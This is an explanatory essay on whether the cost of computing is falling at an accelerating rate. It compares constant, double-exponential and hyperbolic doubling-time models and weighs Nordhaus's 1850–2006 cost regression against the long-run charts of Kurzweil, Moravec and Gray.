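# Is the fall in the cost of computing speeding up? Constant and shrinking doubling times, and how to tell them apart

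## What would it mean for the fall in computing cost to accelerate?

The cost of computing is the price of doing a fixed amount of calculation. It has fallen for more than a century, through mechanical adding machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors to the specialized chips that now train AI systems. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after inflation, between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. People usually describe this fall as a steady percentage a year, which means that each halving of the cost takes the same number of years. Some writers argue that the percentage has been rising, so that each halving takes less time than the last.

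Nordhaus's figure for the total fall in computing cost doesn't show whether the fall sped up. A seven-trillion-fold drop over 156 years averages one halving every 3.7 years, but a slow start and a fast finish would give the same total. To tell the difference, we need to know how the rate changed over that period. "Speeding up" can also mean several different things, some of which happen even when the rate is constant.

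### Cost, price-performance and the logarithmic chart

Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, and the cost of computing is its inverse. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the simplest form of the measure, dividing the calculations per second of a graphics chip (a GPU, the main kind of chip for training AI) by its purchase price in 2024 dollars, excluding electricity and cooling. Nordhaus measures dollars per unit of computing speed and includes estimated operating costs. Economists also use a quality-adjusted price index, which corrects for improvements in the product so that it tracks the price of constant performance. Some researchers use a frontier series, which includes only the machines that were the best yet when they appeared.

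The cost of computing has to be measured in inflation-adjusted dollars, because general inflation hides part of the fall. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, but only 45% more without that adjustment. If inflation jumped, the second figure would drop even if the chips didn't change.

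Suppose that one unit of computing speed costs $1,000,000 in year 0, in real dollars, and that its price halves every two years. The price is $707,107 after one year, $500,000 after two, $250,000 after four and $31,250 after ten. $1,000,000 therefore buys one unit in year 0, two units in year 2 and 32 units in year 10.

On ordinary axes, this series drops steeply and then flattens out near zero. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from $1,000,000 to $500,000 is as tall as the step from $2 to $1, and the series becomes a straight line. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that a straight line on such a chart means a constant growth rate. If the fall in cost accelerates, the line bends downward.

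### The rate of decline and the doubling time

The slope of that line is the quantity in dispute. The rate of decline, g, is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. With c for cost and t for time in years,

g = −d(ln c)/dt.

When g is constant, c = c₀ · e^(−gt), where c₀ is the starting cost. Price-performance has doubled once gt reaches ln 2, which is 0.693. The doubling time, T, is therefore

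T = 0.693/g.

In the invented series, T is 2 years and g is 0.347. The price falls by 29.3% each year, since e^(−0.347) = 0.707.

Authors report these rates in different forms, which are easy to mix up. The yearly fall in cost is 1 − e^(−g), the yearly rise in price-performance is e^g − 1, and the yearly fall in the base-10 logarithm of cost is g/2.303. T is also equal to 0.301 divided by this last rate.

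| T (years) | g | Yearly fall in log₁₀ of cost | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly rise in price-performance | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 15.9% | 18.9% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.151 | 29.3% | 41.4% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.301 | 50% | 100% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.602 | 75% | 300% | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.773 | 1.204 | 93.8% | 1,500% | 0.8 |

Epoch AI's 49% is an annual rise in price-performance, which corresponds to a g of 0.40, a doubling time (T) of 1.7 years and a 33% annual fall in cost. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives the rate in years per order of magnitude. A tenfold improvement every four years means a T of 1.2 years.

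Since T = 0.693/g, differentiating gives dT/dt = −0.693 · (dg/dt)/g². The minus sign means that the doubling time T shrinks exactly when the rate of decline g rises, so the two descriptions are equivalent. A lasting change in g, in either direction, is a second-order trend, as distinct from the trend in cost itself. The fall in computing cost accelerates when the second-order trend is upward.

The equivalence holds only while cost is falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over those five months g was negative, about −0.78 at an annual rate, and no doubling time existed. g is safer to compute with because it passes through zero when a price stops falling, while T goes to infinity as that point approaches.

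The growth rate is also a better measure to average than the doubling time. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled every year. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 12 years and 1 year, which average more than 6 years, but the doubling time over the whole period was 1.7 years.

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that the term "doubling time" should be used only for exponential growth, because otherwise the answer depends on the starting date. In its example of a hyperbolic curve, a quantity takes 540 years to double starting from the year 1000, 490 years from 1100 and 40 years from 2000. This is a fair objection to quoting a single T for a curved trend and extrapolating from it. It doesn't apply to an instantaneous T, the time a doubling would take if g stayed at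 its current value, which is a well-defined function of the date. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a blog post that argues for acceleration, makes the same distinction. Its fitted curve has no single doubling time, only an instantaneous one, which was 0.93 years when the post was published. From here on, T means the instantaneous doubling time.

### Units, dollars and percentages

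Three everyday observations about computer prices sound like evidence on whether g is rising, and are not.

One meaning is that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by more each year than it did the year before. In the invented series, the amount $1,000,000 buys grows by 0.41 units in the first year, 0.59 in the second, 0.83 in the third and 424 in the twenty-first, even though the doubling time T stays at two years. The yearly gain is g times price-performance, so it grows as price-performance does. It would keep growing even if g were falling, provided g fell by less than g² a year. Gains from one generation of machines to the next can therefore get bigger while the rate g is constant or even falling.

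Dollar savings mislead the other way. In the same series, the price falls by $292,893 in the first year, $207,107 in the second, $146,447 in the third and $286 in the twenty-first. Someone who looked only at these savings would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. If the yearly saving is written as g · c, its rate of change is c · (dg/dt − g²), so the savings grow only if g rises by more than g² per year. At a g of 0.35, g would have to rise by more than 0.1225, or over 12 percentage points, every year. Equivalently, the doubling time T would have to shrink by more than 0.693 years, about eight months, every year. No trend could keep that up for long, because a price that kept falling by the first year's $292,893 would reach zero in under three and a half years. Both sides of the dispute therefore expect the dollar savings to shrink.

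Yearly percentages can also mislead. A price cannot fall by more than 100%, so the percentage fall rises more and more slowly as g increases. Halving T from one year to six months doubles g but raises the percentage fall only from 50% to 75%. Halving T again raises it to 93.8%, so a chart of these percentages can make an accelerating trend look as if it is slowing. Percentage growth in price-performance exaggerates the acceleration instead, rising from 100% to 300% to 1,500% over the same two steps. Nordhaus warns in a footnote that, in ordinary percentages, rates of decline can look much smaller than the matching rates of growth.

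Logarithms avoid the problem. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, showed that the change in the natural logarithm is the only indicator of relative change that is symmetric, additive and normed. Symmetric means that a halving and a doubling are equal in size and opposite in sign (−0.693 and +0.693, where percentages give −50% and +100%). Additive means that yearly changes sum to the change over the whole period. Normed means that for small changes the measure agrees with the ordinary percentage.

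### Five shapes a trend can take

An exponential trend has constant g and constant T. Any trend in which g rises and T shrinks is superexponential. The table below lists several versions from the literature on computing, where g₀ and T₀ are the values in year 0, and a, b and k are positive constants that set how fast the trend departs from an exponential.

| Trend | Cost after t years | g | T | Does T reach 0? |
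|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | c₀ · e^(−g₀t) | g₀ | T₀ | No |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | c₀ · e^(−g₀t − at²/2) | g₀ + at | 0.693/(g₀ + at) | No, only approaches it |
| Double exponential | c₀ · e^(−(g₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1)) | g₀ · e^(bt) | T₀ · e^(−bt) | No, only approaches it |
| Hyperbolic | c₀ · (1 − kt/T₀)^(0.693/k) | 0.693/(T₀ − kt) | T₀ − kt | Yes, after T₀/k years |
| Piecewise exponential, break at year τ | c₀ · e^(−g₁t), then c₀ · e^(−g₁τ − g₂(t − τ)) | g₁, then g₂ | 0.693/g₁, then 0.693/g₂ | No |

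Of the smooth cases, the quadratic one accelerates most gently, because g rises by the same amount every year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example from the growth of AI capabilities. If some measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it follows e^(0.05t²), whose logarithm is a parabola.

In a double exponential every year *multiplies* g by the same factor. *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008) derives the shape for runaway prices, which are the mirror image of falling ones. The growth rate grows in proportion to itself, and as the constant of proportion goes to zero the ordinary exponential comes back. For computing, the shape belongs above all to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) he gives a formula for S, the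 calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

The slope of the right-hand side is 0.073 in 1900 and 0.250 in 2000. Dividing 0.301 by each slope gives doubling times of 4.1 years and 1.2 years. Each year, g rises by about 1.2% of its current value.

A hyperbolic trend differs from a double exponential in that T shrinks by a fixed share with each *doubling* rather than each *year*. T therefore shrinks faster as the doublings speed up, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Ord recounts a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and the whole infinite sequence takes four years. In a hyperbolic trend, T falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*,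 Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) wrote this trend with a shape parameter λ, so that T changes by 0.693λ years per year. A negative λ gives a hyperbola and λ = 0 gives an exponential, so the formula is useful for testing one against the other.

A trend that reaches infinity on some end date can differ only slightly from one that never does. If the doubling time T starts at 2 years and falls by 0.02 years (about a week) each year, it reaches zero in year 100. Doubling price-performance exactly doubles the units gained per year under a constant T, while under this hyperbola it multiplies them by 2.04. That extra 2% per doubling is enough to make price-performance infinite by year 100. Ord finds that a trend has an end date exactly when the total time taken by all the small gains on the way to infinity is finite. The total is infinite for the double exponential, even though its T also shrinks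 toward zero, so a shrinking doubling time does not by itself show that a trend has an end date.

Nagy and colleagues call infinite performance physically impossible and conclude that a hyperbolic trend must break down before its end date. Kurzweil rejects solutions that reach infinity because matter and energy appear to be finite. Ord adds that if each step of improvement takes some minimum time, there can be no singularity, however large the gain per step. A hyperbolic fit is useful for what it implies about the decades before the end date.

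Unlike the others, the piecewise exponential has a constant g within each period and a jump at one or more break dates. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals by the computer scientist Jim Gray, describes the history of computing this way: performance per price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics and every year since 1985. Someone who holds this view can agree that computing costs fall faster now than in 1930 and still deny that the fall is accelerating today, because g is constant between breaks. The next break could also slow the fall.

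### Ten years against fifty

The next table shows the invented price series under all five trends. Every column starts at $1,000,000 with a T of 2 years. In the three smooth superexponential columns, T initially shrinks by 0.02 years per year, so g at first rises by 1% of its value each year, a little slower than in Kurzweil's formula. In the last column, T stays at 2 years until year 5, then drops to 1.8 years and stays there.

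| Year | Constant T | Quadratic | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Single break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 | $176,777 | $169,282 | $169,158 | $169,028 | $176,777 |
| 10 | $31,250 | $26,278 | $26,123 | $25,952 | $25,777 |
| 20 | $977 | $488 | $465 | $438 | $548 |
| 30 | $30.52 | $6.42 | $5.42 | $4.28 | $11.65 |
| 50 | 2.98¢ | 0.039¢ | 0.017¢ | 0.0037¢ | 0.53¢ |
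| T in year 50 | 2.00 years | 1.33 years | 1.21 years | 1.00 year | 1.80 years |

After ten years, the prices in the four accelerating columns are within 2% of one another. The constant-T price is about a fifth higher, a small difference after a 32-fold fall. After fifty years, it is 173 times the double-exponential price and about 800 times the hyperbolic price. The single-break trend had the lowest price in year 10, but by year 50 it is much closer to the constant trend than to the curved ones because its T stopped shrinking.

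Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou go further in *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*. They hold that a hyperbolic singularity is practically indistinguishable from a double exponential until the time left before the singularity shrinks to about the length of one step of the process. The two are easier to tell apart in the table, where they differ by a factor of 4.7 by year 50. But those two columns share only their starting T and its initial slope, and an analyst could bring them closer together by choosing each curve's constants freely.

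The ten-year comparison also makes a shrinking T look easier to detect than it is, since a real observer does not know the starting T. A straight line on the logarithmic chart through the double-exponential prices of year 0 and year 10 implies a constant T of 1.9 years and stays within 5% of the true curve over that decade. Extended to year 50, the line gives a price 70 times too high. With fifty years of prices, a line through the first and last differs from the curve by a factor of four near the middle, because the gap on the chart grows with roughly the square of the length of the record.

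Actual prices vary by far more than 5%. According to Epoch AI, buyers of Nvidia's GB300 in the third quarter of 2025 got 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as buyers of its older H100 and H200 chips, even though both generations were selling in quantity. This variation doesn't cancel out quickly, because a year above the trend tends to be followed by another (autocorrelation), and a run of good years can be mistaken for a bend in the trend line. A test on a short record will therefore have little statistical power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real change in T of this size.

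## Who said that doubling times are shrinking, and does the record from 1850 to 2006 agree?

The best-known arguments that T is shrinking date from 1998 to 2001 and are based on charts of about a century of machines. In all of them, price-performance was doubling roughly once a year by the time of writing, but their estimates of how fast it grew before 1950 differ by more than a factor of two. The shape of the whole curve depends on those early decades.

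### Three charts of a century of machines

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) plotted the computing speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), that $1,000 had bought since 1900. The points on his logarithmic chart bend upward, and his caption calls the growth "faster than exponential". He wrote that calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, and that the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. If both are gains per dollar, which is what the chart plots, T was 4.0 years in the first period and 2.0 years in the second. It then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to 12 months in the late 1990s.

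Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that the doubling time, T, stayed at two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, then halved over the next twenty years. The paper summarizes a book chapter based on 150 machines.

Gray's *What Next?* gives a piecewise exponential in which the doubling time T was 7 years from 1890 to 1960, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and 1 year after 1985. He defined performance as operations per second times bits per operation, and price as the price of a system for three years. He wrote cautiously that improvements "seem to be accelerating".

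Gray's last figure is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the talk, he attributes the yearly doubling to hardware that improves by 60% a year and software that improves by 40%. Together they multiply performance by 2.24 a year, but hardware alone would have a T of 1.5 years. His chart's definition of performance excludes software, and in the caption he credits denser chips, so it's unclear whether hardware performance alone doubled every year. If it doubled every 1.5 years instead, T shrank by about a third after 1985, rather than by more than half.

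In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used 49 well-known calculators and computers to estimate the doubling time T. He estimated three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year at the time of writing. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he recalled that he had expected a straight line on the logarithmic chart but got another exponential curve. He concluded that the trend is a double exponential and attributed it to feedback between better computers and growing spending on them.

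Some of Kurzweil's evidence would look the same if the doubling time were constant. He writes that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000, and that the industry now adds another one every day. But if price-performance doubled every year, the daily gain would still pass one MIPS per $1,000 about nine years after the first.

He also writes that the "paradigm shift rate" of technology in general doubles every ten years. That claim is much stronger than his formula for computing, in which g takes 57 years to double.

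Kurzweil's chart is still in circulation. *Transcending Moore's Law* (steve.blog, 2009) repeats that the curve is a double exponential and has held for over 100 years. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson later updated the post with machines up to 2016.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected to the way of thinking behind many such charts, which stretches Moore's law beyond its original meaning. Gordon Moore's observation concerned the cheapest way to manufacture chips, but later writers extended it to processor performance, the economics of computing and social development, often well past the point where his assumptions held. Kurzweil had already addressed this point in his 2001 essay, where he does not rely on Moore's law. Integrated circuits are only the fifth technology in his series, which starts with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890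 US census. He tracks speed per unit cost because it captures improvements in computer design, such as pipelining and caching, that transistor counts miss.

That answer deals with the objection about transistors, but it also makes the claim depend on the price record for the whole century, including the calculators of 1900 to 1945, for which the data are poorest.

### Three years, two years, one year

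*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* gives simplified figures for the doubling time T: three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year at the time of writing. Taken literally, these figures contradict the double exponential trend that Kurzweil describes. In a double exponential that went from 3 years to 1 over the century, T would be √3, or about 1.73 years, in 1950. If T instead falls by one year every half-century, the trend is hyperbolic and T reaches zero in 2050.

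But 1.73 rounds to 2, so we can't tell the two shapes apart from figures in whole years. Even if the curve is a hyperbola, the figures allow very different end dates. If T fell from just under 3.5 years in 1900 to just over 0.5 in 2000, it would round to the same three numbers and reach zero around 2017. If it fell from just over 2.5 years to just under 1.5, it would also round to those numbers but reach zero around 2150. A piecewise exponential with two breaks also fits the three numbers.

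The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data is more informative than the summary. It is a double exponential with a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900 and 2.2 years in 1950, so it doesn't match "three years at the beginning of the century". It does match his 2001 wording, since it averages 2.8 years over 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years over 1950 to 1966. The three-year figure describes the whole period from 1910 to 1950 and was later misapplied to 1900.

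That slip in the date makes the summary look hyperbolic. If each figure is placed at the middle of its period, T drops from three years to two between 1930 and 1958, and from two to one between 1958 and 2000. The second drop takes longer than the first, as a double exponential requires. But the figures are rounded too coarsely to show which curve fits. A straight line from 3 years in 1930 to 1 year in 2000 gives 2.2 years in 1958, a double exponential gives 1.9, and both round to 2. Kurzweil gives no standard errors for his formula, so readers can't judge from his work how well the data support it.

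### How Nordhaus built a cost series

Nordhaus covered the same history with documented data and a statistical model. He found basic price and performance figures for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006, and used 235 observations in his main regression.

Adding machines and modern computers are hard to compare because no single task suits both, so Nordhaus chained several measures together. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time needed for an addition, because nearly all commercial machines did only addition. For later machines, he could use Moravec's formula, which divides the information in one operation by the average time per operation and weights additions seven to one against multiplications.

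For machines from the Second World War to around 1975, Nordhaus used a broader formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time for input and output. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) describes Knight's two datasets, which cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 from 1963 to 1967. They list each computer's operations per second and how many seconds of its time a dollar would rent. For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmark suites, which time a computer on real programs such as file compression, chess and fluid dynamics. The VAX 11-780 minicomputer links the scales. It is rated at one MIPS by convention and is about 150 million times as fast as a person on Nordhaus's scale.

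Errors could build up in a chain with this many links, so Nordhaus had the economist Ray Fair run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer as a check. By these timings, the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, against 410 billion in the chained index. That 15% gap is small for a gain of this size. But the check compares only the two ends of the record. Errors in opposite directions in, for example, the 1960s and the 1980s could cancel out in the total and still distort the doubling times of both decades.

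To estimate costs, he assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. He says these assumptions are crude for some technologies, but they have little effect on g. If the cost at one end of a decade is wrong by 20%, that decade's g is wrong by about 0.02, and most of the values he found are more than ten times as large.

He then fitted a spline, a line made of straight segments that join at fixed dates. With c for the real cost of computing power and t for the calendar year, the equation is

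ln c = α + β₀·t + β₁·max(0, t − 1945) + β₂·max(0, t − 1955) + … + β₆·max(0, t − 1995).

Each max term is zero until its date and then grows by one a year, so each β after the first is the change in slope at that date. The rate of decline g in any period is the sum of the β's that apply by then, with the sign reversed. If computing had followed a constant exponential trend since 1850, β₁ to β₆ would all be close to zero.

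### Two jumps and a slump

The table below converts Nordhaus's coefficients into g and T. The last column gives the average T over the same years in Kurzweil's formula, starting from 1900 in the first row.

| Years | g | Change in g from the period before (standard error) | T | T in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | – | about 115 years | 3.1 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | +0.445 (0.065) | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
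| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | −0.026 (0.108) | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | −0.062 (0.098) | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | −0.147 (0.078) | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | +0.527 (0.083) | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | −0.135 (0.114) | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

T was not constant over the whole record. Before 1945, g was 0.006 with a standard error of 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The jump in 1945 is nearly seven times its standard error. Nordhaus also estimated the year of the break with a Chow test, which tests whether separate regressions before and after a given date fit better than one regression for the whole record. The most likely year was 1944, though he could not firmly rule out the years on either side.

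The break in 1944 is almost certainly real, even though Nordhaus switches from addition time to broader measures of performance at about the same date. A bad splice between the two would shift the level of the series once, but the faster decline lasted for decades. His index also grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed between 1900 and 1978.

After 1945 the record looks much less like a steadily shrinking doubling time, T. The spline could change slope at five more dates, and the growth rate g fell at four of them and rose at one. T lengthened from 1.5 years to 3.2 over four decades, then dropped below one year after 1985. Nordhaus names 1945–1955 and 1985–1995 as the periods of fastest improvement, so improvement was faster in the first decade of electronic computing than in any of the next three.

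Of the five later changes, only the 1985 jump is statistically significant, at more than six times its standard error. The 1975 drop is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of about two. The other three changes could easily be noise. Nordhaus reports no correction for autocorrelation, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these standard errors, but it is very unlikely to be large enough to account for the 1985 jump of 0.527.

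The date of the second break is less certain than the date of the first. Nordhaus estimated 1944 from the data, but he fixed the later dates in advance at ten-year intervals, so "1985" means some time around the mid-1980s. When he split the postwar record at 1980 instead, he found that cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year before the split (T = 1.9 years) and 64% a year after it (T = 1.1 years).

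Nordhaus could neither explain the slump before the second break nor date it. In the regression, progress was slowest in 1975–1985. A cruder comparison of each decade's median machine with the next decade's shows g falling from 0.43 between the 1950s and 1960s to 0.31 between the 1960s and 1970s and 0.29 between the 1970s and 1980s. By this measure, the slowdown began earlier and was shallower.

In Nordhaus's data, the cost of a unit of computing fell about twelvefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but the median machine became only twice as fast and had half as much fast memory. We would expect this if small personal computers were replacing larger machines in the sample. Such a change in the mix of machines could have raised or lowered the measured rate of decline in cost around these dates, but Nordhaus does not test this.

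The points on Moravec's chart scatter less in the 1990s, and he suggests that fiercer competition was eliminating poor performers sooner. If so, the average machine caught up with the best ones for a while. Nordhaus's regression fits a line through all the machines, so this would steepen his line even if the best machines were improving at a constant rate. This may explain part of the 1985 jump, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the jump more than tripled g.

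### Can a smooth curve fit the record?

Between 1945 and 2006, Kurzweil's formula and Nordhaus's regression imply nearly the same total fall in cost, with an average T of 1.6 years in the formula and 1.5 in the regression. But from 1945 to 1985, T shortens steadily in the formula and lengthens steadily in the regression. Cost in the regression then falls fast enough to make up the difference in a single decade.

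Only some of that disagreement counts against Kurzweil. In his formula, g rises by just 0.04 to 0.07 from one decade to the next, while the standard errors on the changes in Nordhaus's regression are about 0.08 to 0.11. An acceleration that small would be undetectable at any single date, so the small declines in 1955 and 1965 don't count against the formula. The 1985 jump does, because it is nine times the size the formula predicts, and so does the slump before it, to a lesser degree.

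Kurzweil does not expect smooth progress and could explain a slump followed by a jump as one technology replacing another, but the dates don't fit. In his theory, each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and leveling off as it nears its limits, until a new one takes over. Transistors entered the computers in Nordhaus's sample in 1956, but g did not rise in the decade that followed. The 1985 jump came 14 years after the first microprocessor, well into the era of the integrated circuit, when no new technology was taking over. Nordhaus also notes that the gains of the last three decades in his record came from a largely unchanged design, the stored-program computer of 1946, running on descendants of Intel's first microprocessor.

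A piecewise exponential with breaks in 1945 and the mid-1980s fits better. It captures the two changes that are statistically clear, with a doubling time of about 1.9 years between the breaks and about 1.0 afterward. Gray drew something similar in *What Next?*. This is a weaker claim than Kurzweil's, because two accelerations in 156 years give little reason to expect a third, and no reason to expect it by a particular date.

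### The quarrel over the years before 1945

The claims cover different periods, so they seem to disagree more than they do. The next table averages Nordhaus's rates over the years each claim covers.

| Claim | Years | T as claimed | T from Nordhaus's regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1900–1940 | 4.0 | about 115 |
| | 1940–1980 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| | 1980s | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Gray, *What Next?* | 1890–1960 | 7 | 7.0 |
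| | 1955–1985 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| | 1985–1999 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 3 | 11.2 |
| | 1950–1966 | 2 | 1.6 |
| | 2001 | 1 | 1.1 |

Everyone roughly agrees about the years after 1940. Moravec, for example, found a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, and Nordhaus's regression gives a gain of about 730,000. But a long average can hide changes in the doubling time, T. Moravec's steady two-year doubling covers a period in which T rose from 1.5 years to 3.2, by Nordhaus's estimate.

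Gray's figure of seven years matches the regression almost exactly, but only because it averages 55 years of near-stagnation with 15 years of very fast progress. In Nordhaus's data, T was never close to seven years between 1890 and 1960.

The main disagreement is over the mechanical era. Moravec says calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. In his median figures, the cost of a unit of computing fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s.

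Nordhaus's figure deserves more trust, mainly because he went back to original records. He began with Moravec's data but found little documentation for them and some outright errors, so he set out to verify everything, as he explains in *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of the study. His own early data are thin. He and a research assistant gathered figures on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, which is too small an error to turn a tenfold gain into a thousandfold one.

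A test from 1909 suggests that the gains were modest. The Burroughs Adding Machine Company timed a clerk adding a long column of figures by hand and then with its machine, and the machine was six times as fast. Burroughs had no reason to understate the advantage. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five.

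A smooth acceleration over the whole century requires steady gains before 1945. If cost barely fell until then and suddenly began to halve every year and a half, the record shows one abrupt change in rate. A smooth curve that fit both 1930 and 1950 would have to keep steepening just as sharply through the 1960s and 1970s, when g was drifting down.

### How many independent records are there?

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on the same list of machines. Gray names Moravec as a source for his chart, along with Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell. The source list for Kurzweil's 2005 chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's table of processors and his 1988 book *Mind Children*, among a dozen or so museum sites, magazines and histories. Gray and Kurzweil both report that T fell to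 one year, but their findings rest partly on the same numbers Moravec used.

Nordhaus is a partial exception, because he took the idea and the starting list from Moravec but got most of his data elsewhere. For 1945 to 1961 he relied largely on technical surveys by the US Army, supplemented by Knight's estimates up to 1966. For machines up to 2003 he used a compilation by John McCallum, and he rated the last few years' machines himself. His measurements are therefore a real check on Moravec's, though his choice of machines may be less of one. If Moravec's list favored famous computers over typical ones in some decades, Nordhaus's study could have the same bias even if every price were correct.

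In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled long-run records of information technology. AI Impacts reports that their computing data come largely from Moravec, with some additions. A 2014 series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber appears to extend the same data. In that series price-performance rose by 14.2 factors of ten in the 74 years after 1940, which is a T of 1.6 years. T averaged 1.7 years over the first six decades and 1.2 years from 2000 to 2014. This acceleration is mild compared with Kurzweil's, in which T fell from three years to one, and the series starts at about the point where mechanical machines drop out of the record.

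Nagy and colleagues formally tested the superexponential claim using data from Koh and Magee, so their result for computing is also based largely on the machines Moravec listed.

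## Does a formal test reject a constant doubling time?

Moravec, Gray and Kurzweil did not test whether chance could explain the bends in their charts. Nagy and colleagues did so in 2011 and rejected a constant doubling time for computing per dollar and for five other measures of information technology. But several patterns of shrinking doubling time fit their data about equally well, and much of the evidence against a constant doubling time appears to come from slow progress before 1940.

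### Six series of records

Koh and Magee collected the data, which measure how well machines have stored, transmitted and processed information since the nineteenth century. They used two measures for each task, one of which includes cost. The table shows the constant rates from their *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), found by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each series. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The last column treats the rates as compound annual growth.

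| Measure | Years | Growth per year (95% interval) | R² | T in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information stored per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% (±1.6) | 0.92 | 3.7 |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% (±3.1) | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% (±2.7) | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| Bandwidth per length of cable per dollar | 1850–2004 | 19.1% (±2.8) | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% (±2.7) | 0.94 | 2.2 |
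| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% (±2.5) | 0.95 | 2.6 |

Only the last row measures the price-performance of computing. The row above it tracks the speed of the fastest machine, regardless of price. Speed grew faster than speed per dollar, which suggests that buyers of the fastest machines came to spend more on each one.

All six are frontier series, which include a machine only if no earlier machine beat it. Nagy and colleagues chose this method because the historical data are incomplete, and a missing ordinary machine could distort an average but doesn't affect a series of records.

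If all six series show a shrinking T, that is closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to six. The two computing measures cover the same kinds of machine, and so do the two storage measures and the two bandwidth measures.

### The shape parameter

Koh and Magee's straight line has the equation

ln y = α + βt + ε(t),

where y is performance, t is the year, α and β are constants and ε is random error. For computing per dollar, β is the rate of decline, g. Nagy and colleagues looked at how far the actual points fell from this line and found that two of its assumptions failed. The points did not scatter evenly around a straight line, and the errors of neighboring points were not independent. They relaxed both assumptions.

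To allow for a bend, they used the Box-Cox transformation, (y^λ − 1)/λ, a standard tool for straightening curved data. As the shape parameter λ approaches zero, the transformation becomes ln y. Setting it equal to α + βt and solving for ln y gives

ln y = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t).

The slope of this trend is g = β/(1 + λ(α + βt)). Since T = 0.693/g,

T = 0.693 · (1 + λ(α + βt))/β.

The year t appears only once in this expression, multiplied by 0.693λ, so T changes by 0.693λ years per year. If λ is zero, the curve is an exponential. If λ is positive, T lengthens, and if λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola that ends in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β.

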